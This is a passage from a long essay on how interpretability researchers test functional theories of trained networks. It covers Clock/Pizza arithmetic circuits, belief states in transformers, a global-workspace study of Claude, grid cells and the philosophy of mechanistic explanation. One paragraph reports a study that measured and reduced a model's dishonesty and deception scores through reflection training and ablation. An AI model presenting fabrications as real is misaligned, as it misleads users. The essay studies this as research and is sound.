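This is the Pizza's score. It comes from ordinary neurons that only add waves, with no need to multiply *a*'s cosine by *b*'s.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the shifts determine the shape formed by the neurons' inputs. If the shifts for *a* and *b* are always the same, the inputs form a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps *a* and *b* separate. Under the theorem's conditions, the inputs cannot form the single circle that the Clock requires.

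The team then examined one of Zhong and colleagues' published Clock networks. Within one frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the pattern of shifts was almost the same with ordinary attention as with constant attention. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus.

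This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer have similar neurons, but it is harder to reconcile with the difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that activations in the Clock network were also strongest when *a* and *b* were close, but the right answer's score in Zhong's Clock network depended only slightly on *a* − *b*. Later weights may partly cancel the activations' dependence on *a* − *b*. If so, the networks would share their first steps but differ in how they reach the final score.

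Whether the disc and the torus count as one solution is partly a matter of definition. Projecting the torus onto two dimensions gives the disc, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this as a reason to place both in one family. But the projection loses information about *a* and *b*, so opposite inputs cause problems for networks with a disc but not for those with a torus.

### What the mathematics contributed

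Knowing what task the networks were trained on settled Marr's computational level but left the algorithmic level open, as with the cash register. Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock from the Pizza because they had written down both formulas and so knew what to measure. Similarly, Wu and colleagues could prove how the two readings of the permutation networks were related only because representation theory provided exact definitions of both.

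Representation theory also gave Chughtai and colleagues a complete list of the irreducible representations the network might use. S5 has seven, so they could check the network's scores against every one that might help it tell permutations apart. But the list didn't determine how the neurons used the representations, and the coset reading and the ρ-set circuit both came from re-examining the weights.

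Researchers therefore had to do more than confirm known solutions. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) says of the earlier work that the solution was well known and that interpretability provided evidence that the network had learned it. This is fair for the trigonometric identities, but Zhong and colleagues presented the Pizza algorithm as previously undescribed, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their algorithm. The mathematics behind these algorithms was old, but researchers had to work out how a network might use it.

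*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the theory to multiplication modulo *n*, which is not a group because some numbers have no inverse. Modulo 10, for example, nothing multiplied by 2 gives 1. But 2, 4, 6 and 8 form a group with 6 as the identity. In a transformer trained on this kind of task, the computation seemed to divide into separate regions, each with its own waves and inverses. This structure explained a substantial part of the network's scores. A theory designed for groups was thus useful for deciding where to look in a network whose task only partly resembled one.

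*Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem that the representation algorithm gives the right answer from the empirical finding that trained networks use it. Researchers still have to train a particular network to find out which representations it will use.

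## Functional theories that predicted structure in advance

Researchers found the circuits for group multiplication by examining trained weights. In a few other cases, researchers used a theory to predict what structure a network should contain and then looked for it.

A successful prediction favours a theory over a rival only if the rival made the result less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

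odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

If a result has a 90% chance under a theory and a 10% chance under its rival, observing it multiplies the odds in favor of the theory by nine. If the chance under the rival is 85%, the odds barely change, however striking the result looks. The evidence is also stronger if the prediction came first, because someone who has already seen the result can adjust the theory or the analysis until it fits, which can make the 90% figure unreliable.

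### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose a machine prints As and Bs and has two hidden states. In state 1 it prints A with probability 0.8, and in state 2 it prints B with probability 0.8. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the symbols can predict best by tracking the probability that the machine is in state 1. Suppose this starts at 0.5 and the machine prints two As:

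1. The first A raises it to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
2. The possible switch lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The second A raises it to (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 0.92.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call such a set of probabilities a belief state. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of processes like this one, and expected to find the belief states in the activations. Their general rule for updating a belief is:

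η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. T(x) is a table that gives, for each ordered pair of states, the probability that the machine prints *x* and moves from the first to the second. The rule accounts for the printed symbol and the possible change of state in one step, so the first A in the example takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.74.

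Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. The beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Anyone who knows the process can calculate this pattern without looking at a network.

Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer for each input and fitted a linear map from these activations, *a*, to the beliefs, *b*:

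b ≈ Wa + c

The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. This map has only 195 adjustable numbers (3 × 64 + 3), so it had much less freedom than the flexible maps that fitted algorithms to untrained networks. Shai and colleagues also ran several controls:

- They repeated the analysis at different stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, so it did not come from the architecture or the random starting weights.
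- They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. The error was about the same as before.
- They gave each input the belief that belonged to another input, which kept the fractal but broke its connection with the activations. The map then sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

The controls are good evidence that the pattern is in the activations, but they don't show that the network tracks beliefs. It might track only the odds of the next symbol. In the two-state example, if the belief just before a symbol is *b*, the probability that the symbol is A is:

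0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b

A belief of 0.74 gives 0.644, and anyone who knows one number can calculate the other. Mess3 has much the same problem, because beliefs that are far apart also give very different odds for the next symbol. A network that computed only those odds could have produced a similar picture, so the fractal is weaker evidence for belief tracking than it looks.

### Different beliefs, same odds

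To separate the two accounts, researchers need a process in which different beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began would reason as follows:

| Symbols seen | What the machine will print next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
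|---|---|---|---|
| none | any of the three steps, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | the random bit | 1/2 | 0 |

A network that tracked beliefs would distinguish these three situations, but one that kept only the probabilities of the next symbol would not.

The experiment used a process called Random–Random–XOR, which prints two random bits and then their XOR. Suppose an observer knows that the process has just printed the first bit. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit was, but the observer needs to remember the bit to predict the symbol after that. The process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol.

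Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the transformer's representations of these beliefs were. The distances closely matched those between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched those between next-symbol odds, with an R² of 0.31. This is much better evidence for the theory than the fractal, because the rival gave good reason to expect a different result.

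However, the linear map recovered the belief states only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the transformer's layers, and not from the final layer or any other single layer. Their explanation is that the final layer needs only the odds of the next symbol, so the network can discard other distinctions before then. That is sensible, but a theory is easier to satisfy if it allows the beliefs to be spread over any combination of layers. Joining the layers also gives the map more numbers to fit. Shai and colleagues ran the controls with held-out inputs and shuffled beliefs for Mess3, but for Random–Random–XOR they do report that the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

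A good predictor may not need to carry beliefs forward. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single internal state, so it loses any information about the past that it doesn't store. A transformer, however, can look back at the earlier symbols and recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues concede that the theory's implications for transformers are much less clear. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random–Random–XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

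The hand-built network shows that the prediction could have failed even if the theory of the task was right. Shai and colleagues were testing that theory together with an assumption about what training tends to produce. Their success is therefore more informative about trained networks, but a failure would have been hard to interpret, since either the theory or the assumption could have been wrong.

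Infinitely many hidden machines can produce the same stream of symbols with the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues use the smallest description of the process, but the network never saw any hidden states. Their successful prediction supports the claim that the network distinguishes pasts that lead to different futures, but not the further claim that it represents one particular machine.

It is also unclear whether the represented beliefs affect the network's predictions, though further experiments could settle this. Shai and colleagues did not change a represented belief to see whether the predictions changed with it, and they say they have not shown a circuit that updates the beliefs.

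### Where the architecture matters

A theory of the best predictions doesn't specify how a network reaches them. In transformers trained on Mess3, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined the activations between the attention step and the neurons that follow it. These activations also formed a fractal, but one markedly different from that of the belief states. Only the final representations matched the predicted pattern.

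The explanation is that attention adds up a contribution from each earlier symbol, with weights that in these networks decline with distance. The two-state machine shows why such a sum can't update beliefs correctly. After one A and the possible switch, the belief is 0.74. After two As and two possible switches, it is 0.84. So the most recent A would have to add 0.24 to the starting belief of 0.5, and the one before it about 0.10. If a B subtracts what an A would have added in the same position, the sum for B followed by A is 0.5 − 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.64. The correct belief is 0.57, because the effect of each symbol depends on what the observer already believed.

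The theory of optimal prediction alone predicts the wrong pattern at the intermediate step. Adding a fact about the architecture explains the observed pattern, but researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the pattern. To test it properly, they would need to calculate the intermediate pattern for a process that nobody had yet examined. That seems feasible for small processes, since the calculation requires only the process and the form of the attention weights.

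### Natural language has no known generator

The same approach is much harder to apply to language models, because nobody knows what process generates natural language. Shai and colleagues point out that any collection of text can in principle be described as the output of a hidden-state machine, if the machine may have infinitely many states. The theory therefore covers any text, but no one can calculate which shape to look for without knowing the machine's states and probabilities.

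Their experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. A full set of beliefs about the process behind natural language would need more dimensions than the model has, so the model would have to compress them. The theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions the model would keep. Two beliefs that are distinct in the theory might occupy the same point in the model, and this could be interpreted either as a failure of the theory or as compression.

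Board games are an easier case. In Othello, the position determines which moves can follow, so the belief states correspond to board positions. This accounts for the Othello network's representation of the board, but researchers had already found that representation, so it supports the theory less than a new prediction would. Earlier work on language models also found that information about distant future words is strongest in the middle layers, which fits the results for Random–Random–XOR. Many other theories would also predict this, since the last layers have to choose the next word.

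### A workspace in a language model

Researchers who have no generating process to calculate from can borrow a theory of function from elsewhere. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic did this with global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. According to this theory, many specialised processes work separately and without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the other processes.

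Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. On average over a thousand prompts, moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later. The J-space consists of combinations of a small number of these directions.

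They chose the directions only because the model was disposed to verbalise them, and then tested whether these directions did the other things a workspace should do. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that, like this one, had an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

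Another test used a passage in Spanish. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it had to name the language. It also changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the model had to name an author who wrote in that language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If these directions only made the model say particular words, the replacement should not have produced Victor Hugo, so this is good evidence that the model uses them in reasoning.

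Gurnee and colleagues also looked for structural signs of a workspace:

| Expected structure | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of the system acts as a workspace | content of the J-lens at different depths | coherent, lasting concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way through |
| Limited capacity | number of J-lens directions active above chance | typically about 25, accounting for under 10% of the variation in activations |
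| Broadcast to later layers | response of the next layer's neurons | up to about ten times as strong as for random directions |
| Broadcast to later words | effect of removing the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space content | the rate of reporting a planted concept fell from 54% to 9%, with no such fall for random heads |

These findings are less independent than they look. The first layers of a transformer contain little beyond the current word, and the last layers have to encode the next one. The J-lens measures effects on output, so we would expect it to find other concepts mainly in the middle layers, whether or not the model has a workspace.

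The measured capacity depends on how one counts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. Global workspace theory predicts a limit but gives no number for a language model, so a capacity of 25, six or one could count as a success for the theory.

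### Readings weaker than a workspace

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. They see close parallels between language models and the brain but also important differences, such as the models' lack of the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain.

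Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is also a workspace of the traditional kind, which connects specialised modules. They think the evidence strongly supports the weakest claim but is inconclusive about whether the representations form a unified stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown clearly separate modules.

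Butlin and his co-authors also suggest that J-space directions might have such wide influence because of how they were selected. The J-lens picks out directions that tend to affect the output, and these may have large effects inside the model for many unrelated reasons. Comparing them with random directions doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would use directions that affect the output just as strongly but that the J-lens did not select.

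Neel Nanda offers a simpler functional theory. A model that reasons in several steps has to store intermediate results, and it is efficient for different circuits to read and write each concept in the same format. He calls this a "cognitive space" or working memory. He found the evidence for it compelling and replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. But he was less convinced by some of the structural details and took no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

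Nanda's theory explains the spider result just as well. It can also explain the Spanish passage, because a circuit that exchanges information with only one other circuit wouldn't need the shared format. To favour a global workspace over working memory, researchers need results they wouldn't expect from working memory.

One candidate is ignition. Dehaene and Naccache say that in the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers widespread, sustained activity or quickly fades. Their first draft noted that nobody had shown this for the J-space and proposed testing it with stimuli of gradually increasing strength. Activity in the first layers should rise gradually, while the workspace should switch on suddenly.

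In an analysis added after that draft, Gurnee and colleagues blended the representations of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they switched abruptly from one country to the other. The measurement didn't use the J-lens, yet the change came at the depth where J-lens results had suggested the workspace began.

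This comes closer to an advance prediction than the other structural findings. But earlier research had already found that middle-layer representations in language models tend to switch abruptly when researchers blend inputs, so the result should not have been unlikely under a rival theory. The agreement about depth is more informative, though any model that has to identify the country a sentence mentions might do so just before it uses the answer.

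Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test in which the model has to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept from the early part of the workspace barely affected naming but made the model fail to avoid it about five times as often. If the workspace were simply a store of intermediate results, we would more naturally expect both tasks to suffer. The difference favours a role for the workspace in deliberate control, although the theory had not specified which layers would matter.

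Gurnee and colleagues predicted that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted and asked to reflect should also affect what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to produce reflections based on ethical principles, then tested it without asking for any. On one test, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting a fabrication as real. Removing the J-space directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but left the untrained version's score at 0.25.

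Many theories could explain why training on honest reflections improved honesty. The removal experiment is more specific because it suggests the improvement depended on the J-space. On a second test, of deception, removing J-space directions reversed only part of the gain, so the rest may have depended on something else.

Other results fit the theory less well, and it is unclear how much they count against it. A broadcast representation should work in many different tasks, so replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, these replacements gave the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked especially badly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model might handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the J-lens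 might have found the wrong directions for them. The second explanation could be used to excuse almost any failure unless researchers had an independent way to check the lens.

The claim that automatic processing doesn't need the workspace has a similar difficulty. Continuing a Spanish passage seems automatic, and naming an author seems deliberate, but the distinction is less intuitive for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needed the J-space. To test the theory, researchers would have to classify the tasks before running the experiment.

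The borrowed theory was still useful because it suggested that a tool designed to find reportable concepts might also find the ones used in reasoning, and it gave the team several experiments they might not otherwise have tried. This is a good reason to use the theory when searching for structure, but a weaker reason to prefer it over a working-memory account, which makes many of the same predictions with fewer assumptions.

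### Grid cells and the choice of target

The dispute over grid cells shows how a theory can seem to predict a structure that researchers have partly built in. Grid cells are neurons in mammalian brains that fire when an animal is at any of many locations arranged in a hexagonal lattice. One proposed function is path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

Several teams trained neural networks to do path integration and found units that responded in similar lattices. According to Schaeffer, high-profile papers claimed that such training robustly and generically produced grid-like units. If true, this would have strongly supported the idea that grid cells exist because animals need to track their position.

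In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues used the mathematics of pattern formation to explain the lattices. The explanation depends on what the network is trained to output, which is often the activity of simulated place cells that each respond around one location. In the most important version, a place cell's response is a narrow bump minus a wider one, so it is positive at the centre and negative in a surrounding ring.

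This shape favours a particular spacing. If the two bumps have widths σ₁ and σ₂, and equal total size, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency *k* in the response is:

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero when *k* is zero, rises to a peak, then falls. If the wider bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strongest wave has a length of about 6.5σ₁. For example, if σ₁ is 10 centimetres, the strongest wave is about 65 centimetres long. With a single bump and nothing subtracted, the strength is greatest at zero frequency, so no wavelength stands out.

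A network with limited resources can reproduce its targets best by using the strongest waves. Requiring activity to be non-negative then helps select a hexagonal pattern. Three waves of amplitude 1 in directions 60 degrees apart add up to peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5, while a single wave has peaks and troughs of equal size. The hexagonal pattern therefore loses less when negative values are not allowed.

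In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the claim that path integration produces grids. They trained many networks of different designs and found that most learned to track position, but only a few output targets produced grid-like units. Those targets had the subtracted bump, a single location for each place cell, and similar widths within a narrow range. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues summarised the result in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), writing that trained networks almost always path-integrate but almost never develop grids unless researchers insert them by separate means.

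Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that this was entirely consistent with their theory, because hexagonal grids appeared in exactly the conditions where the theory predicted them.

Both sides have a good point, because they are defending different claims. The simulations refute the broad claim that path integration is enough to produce grids, but support the narrower claim that certain targets, together with non-negative activity, produce them. We learn much less about function from the narrower claim. The calculation above involves the shape of the place cells but not movement, so finding a lattice in a network is weak evidence that path integration caused it.

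Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also reported grid-like units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. If they are right, several tasks can lead to the same structure, so even a perfect lattice wouldn't identify the network's function.

In comments published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of theories of grid cells, a referee argues that if biologists already knew the relevant constraints on the brain, they could train a network under those constraints and use the appearance of grids to support a proposed function, while if they already knew the function, they could use the network to discover the constraints. The referee notes that critics faulted Sorscher and others for trying to do both at once. Researchers who try new targets until grids appear may learn which targets work, but each new attempt makes the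 final success less surprising.

The belief-state experiments had less of this problem. The transformers were trained only to predict the next symbol, so their training targets did not contain the fractal that the experiments found. A comparable test for grid cells would need independent evidence about the brain's place cells. If researchers used recordings to determine the shape and width of those cells' responses before training a network, the theory would have to predict both whether a lattice appeared and how far apart its peaks were.

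## Whether function must come first

The grid-cell dispute is one case of a wider argument about trained networks. Some people think researchers need a theory of function before they can interpret a network's structure, and others think researchers can discover the function by studying the structure. A third group doubts that anyone needs to find a single correct interpretation.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

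The best-known experiment supporting the view that function must come first used a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. They could record or disable any of the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors, and they treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

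In a test modelled on brain lesion studies, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one game. Engineers know how this chip works, and no part of it is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Its transistors form simple devices, such as adders, that any program can use. But a neuroscientist who had only the lesion results might conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was a "Donkey Kong transistor", dedicated to that game.

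Binary addition suggests how such a result could arise. Adding 4 and 1 (100 + 001) involves no carrying, but adding 3 and 1 (011 + 001) involves carrying twice. Suppose one game adds 4 and 1 when it starts, and another adds 3 and 1. Disabling a transistor that handles carrying would stop only the second game, even though the transistor does nothing specific to that game.

Recordings of transistors were misleading in a similar way. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

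The lesion test on the chip is a strong reason not to infer a part's function from a single kind of lesion. It is weaker evidence that a theory of function has to come first, because more structural work could have exposed the mistake. A researcher could have run hundreds of other programs, fed chosen numbers into the adder and traced its wires. The test also relied on a functional assumption, that the chip's abilities divide up by game. Someone who had divided them by instruction, such as "add" or "compare", would have learned much more from the same lesions.

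The chip's designers deliberately built general-purpose parts, so a part that seems specific to one game almost certainly isn't. Nobody designed a trained language model's neurons, and some of them might really serve only one task.

### Choosing what to explain

Marr gave the classic argument for starting with the task. In *Vision* (1982), he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Without an understanding of aerodynamics, it is hard to tell why feathers have the shape they do or which of their properties matter.

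Marr's advice to start with the task is hard to apply to language models. Researchers already know the overall task, which for most of training is to predict the next token, but they can infer almost nothing from it about a particular neuron in layer 28. The advice would help if they had a theory of the smaller tasks into which the model divides the work. Linguistics and mathematics suggest some candidates, but the model may divide the work differently.

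The philosopher Carl Craver makes a more modest claim in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), and it is harder to reject. He holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if researchers can change the phenomenon by changing the part, and can change the part's activity by producing the phenomenon. Suppose a language model answers "What is 8 + 5?" with "The answer is 13." If the phenomenon is getting the sum right, the mechanism includes whatever handles the numbers. If the phenomenon is replying in English, it includes whatever selects the language. Researchers could not determine by measurement which of these is *the* mechanism behind the answer.

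Researchers who prefer to start with structure still need to choose a phenomenon to explain, but they can choose "gets the sum right" without having any idea how the model does it. They can also revise their choice if what they find in the network shows that it was a bad one. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describe how scientists often redefine a phenomenon after learning about the parts behind it, and call this reconstituting the phenomenon. In the chip, researchers would replace "starts *Donkey Kong*" with "carries a 1".

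### Structure as a check on function

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. For example, a psychologist might explain memory by saying that people encode, store and retrieve information. This implies that something in the brain does the storing, even though the explanation sounds independent of the brain. If neuroscientists found that retrieving a memory also rewrote it, the psychologist would have to revise the account.

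Many philosophers of psychology have held that functional explanations are independent of structural ones, because very different structures can perform the same function. A cash register can carry a 1 with gears or with silicon. Piccinini and Craver can accept that structures vary in this way, since a complete account of a mechanism needs only the details that matter, and the metal in the gears usually doesn't. But they reject the idea that a functional analysis could be right whatever the parts were doing. The first account of modular addition was a sketch of a mechanism, and researchers had to return to the weights to fill in the missing details.

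Piccinini and Craver's argument doesn't require structure to come first. It concerns what makes a functional account true, and one could accept all of it while still advising researchers to begin with a guess about function. A functional sketch has to exist before anyone can correct it.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, are more directly concerned with how to do the research. They argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, and discover how the parts work together by combining several methods. Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, with about 50,000 parameters in five early layers. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues studied it as follows:

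1. They generated the image that most activated each neuron and sorted the neurons into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors.
2. They traced connections backwards from the curve detectors to find out what drove them.
3. They checked how the curve detectors responded to ordinary photographs.
4. They considered a rival reading, on which the neurons detected particular curved objects. Synthetic images counted against it, because the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled.
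5. They set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their explanation, and found that its responses were very similar to those of the original.

If the team had misunderstood how lines combine into curves, their hand-built circuit would probably have behaved differently from the original, which is why Kästner and Crook consider it a severe test. Similar responses alone would not rule out another algorithm, but the new circuit also had the same structure. The team did all this without a theory of what the rest of the network used curves for.

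But the researchers did start with some functional ideas. They looked for features and circuits because they expected to find them. They could recognise Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle, because vision scientists had already described them. Kästner and Crook accept that shared concepts are part of the method. Their example therefore shows that researchers can discover a particular circuit's function without assuming it at the start, although they may need to borrow existing concepts.

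The curve circuit also shows why some researchers prefer to start from the network and work outwards. Once the team had identified the line detectors, they could read a curve detector's weights as a list of which lines, in which places, make up a curve. Explaining each part narrowed the possible explanations for the next.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. If each of five labels in a chain has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. Rebuilding the whole circuit is a useful safeguard because it tests the labels together.

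Studying structure can also reveal a function that the task doesn't suggest. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a paper label saying "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted the mistake. That seems too strong, since anyone who thought of adding a label could have tested its effect, but a theorist who assumed that CLIP recognised objects by their appearance would have had little reason to try.

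Kästner and Crook want to explain whole models, and it is less clear whether this approach can do that. Curve detection is a small part of one image network. Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur many times within a network, that researchers can automate some of the work, and that findings may transfer between models. They also say that networks can be broken down into parts to different degrees, and that researchers can find out how far only by trying. This is a good reason to try, but it leaves open how much of a large language model researchers will be able to explain this way.

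### What an early theory can hide

The neuron doctrine in neuroscience shows how a theory can organise a field and also narrow it. According to the doctrine, the neuron is the fundamental unit of the nervous system. Santiago Ramón y Cajal defended it in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries against Camillo Golgi, who thought nervous tissue formed one continuous network. They argued mainly about structure. Later versions of the doctrine are about function. In these, neurons are the brain's units of computation, or even the only part of the brain that matters for behaviour and thought.

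Astrocytes, another type of brain cell, are a problem for these later versions. They can both release and remove the chemicals that carry signals across the gaps between neurons. Scientists who recorded only from neurons could not have discovered this.

But one can also treat the doctrine as advice to organise research around neurons. The discovery about astrocytes doesn't refute this advice, since studying neurons might still be the most productive approach with the tools available. The advice would be bad if neurons did very little, but it doesn't require that they do everything important. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith drew a similar distinction for adaptationism, which can be a claim about how powerful natural selection is or a policy of looking for adaptations first.

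"Function first" is ambiguous in the same way. It can be advice to begin with a guess about what a part does, which may work well for some networks and badly for others. It can also be the claim that structural findings can't decide between rival interpretations without a theory of function. This is false as a general claim. When two components each copied an input X, interventions were enough to show that both mattered, without anyone having to say what the network was for. The claim seems much more plausible for the AND/OR gate, where every further measurement inside the gate supports both interpretations.

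Researchers who follow the advice may forget that they adopted the theory only as a guide. If they search only for a global workspace, or only for directions that stand for concepts, everything they find will be of that kind. They will need another method to find what they missed.

### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers have to extract. This "ur-explanation" consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stricter test than predicting the final answer, because rival algorithms, such as the Clock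 and the Pizza, can give the same answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument for believing in scientific theories, according to which a theory far from the truth would need a miracle to make so many accurate new predictions. They first argue that a network that predicts new data extremely well has probably learned something about the real structure of the world. They then argue that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the network's activations at every layer and its representations hold up under interventions.

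A simple version of this argument leaves out the number of wrong explanations. Suppose researchers could propose 1,000 explanations, of which one is right. The right one always passes a test, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of passing. About 50 wrong explanations will then pass, so an explanation that passes has only about a 2% chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are aware of this problem and cite a version by the philosophers Dawid and Hartmann that avoids it. But that version depends on how often theories in a field make successful predictions, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for interpretability.

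They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but its success doesn't show that. The two readings of the gate-like neuron, "both are present" and "at least one is absent", are equally successful, so success gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Perhaps the ur-explanation is unique in the sense that a network performs only one series of calculations. One can always write these out in full, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the result the "straightforward explanation". It matches every activation perfectly, but they don't regard it as a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. They also hold that what counts as illuminating depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. So a network could perform only one series of calculations and still have several equally good explanations.

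Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the idea that researchers can collect structural findings without any theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are sparse and stored as directions, and choosing the TopK or JumpReLU activation rule adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. They call such theories about how networks work in general "model theory". They think interpretability always needs model theory but needs very little "domain theory", meaning knowledge of the model's subject. Someone interpreting a protein model, for example, should need only minimal knowledge of proteins and could hope to learn more about them from the model.

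The evidence on whether researchers can start with structure is mixed. They needed a good deal of mathematics, including representation theory, to explain the networks that multiplied permutations. Someone who had never heard of Base64 would have struggled to see why one neuron responded to both "pr" and apparently meaningless strings. A researcher could perhaps learn about Base64 by studying the model, but it is harder to imagine someone rediscovering representation theory that way.

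Extracting an explanation also requires people to be able to understand it. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no person could grasp however well someone explained them. They therefore conjecture that people can understand everything important about how a system behaves, or most of it in a weaker version, if the system is below some level of complexity, which they leave undefined. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They consider some version of it necessary for interpretability to succeed, but they don't argue that it is true.

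Kästner and Crook are optimistic too, because biologists have repeatedly invented concepts for unfamiliar systems. This is some evidence that people can learn many new concepts, but much weaker evidence that they can learn most of the concepts in a network, since biologists can't list the concepts they failed to invent.

The conjecture matters more for some purposes than others. People who understand 90% of what is important in a model may be able to improve it or learn from it, but someone checking whether it is dangerous may need to understand the other 10%.

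### Doing without a single reading

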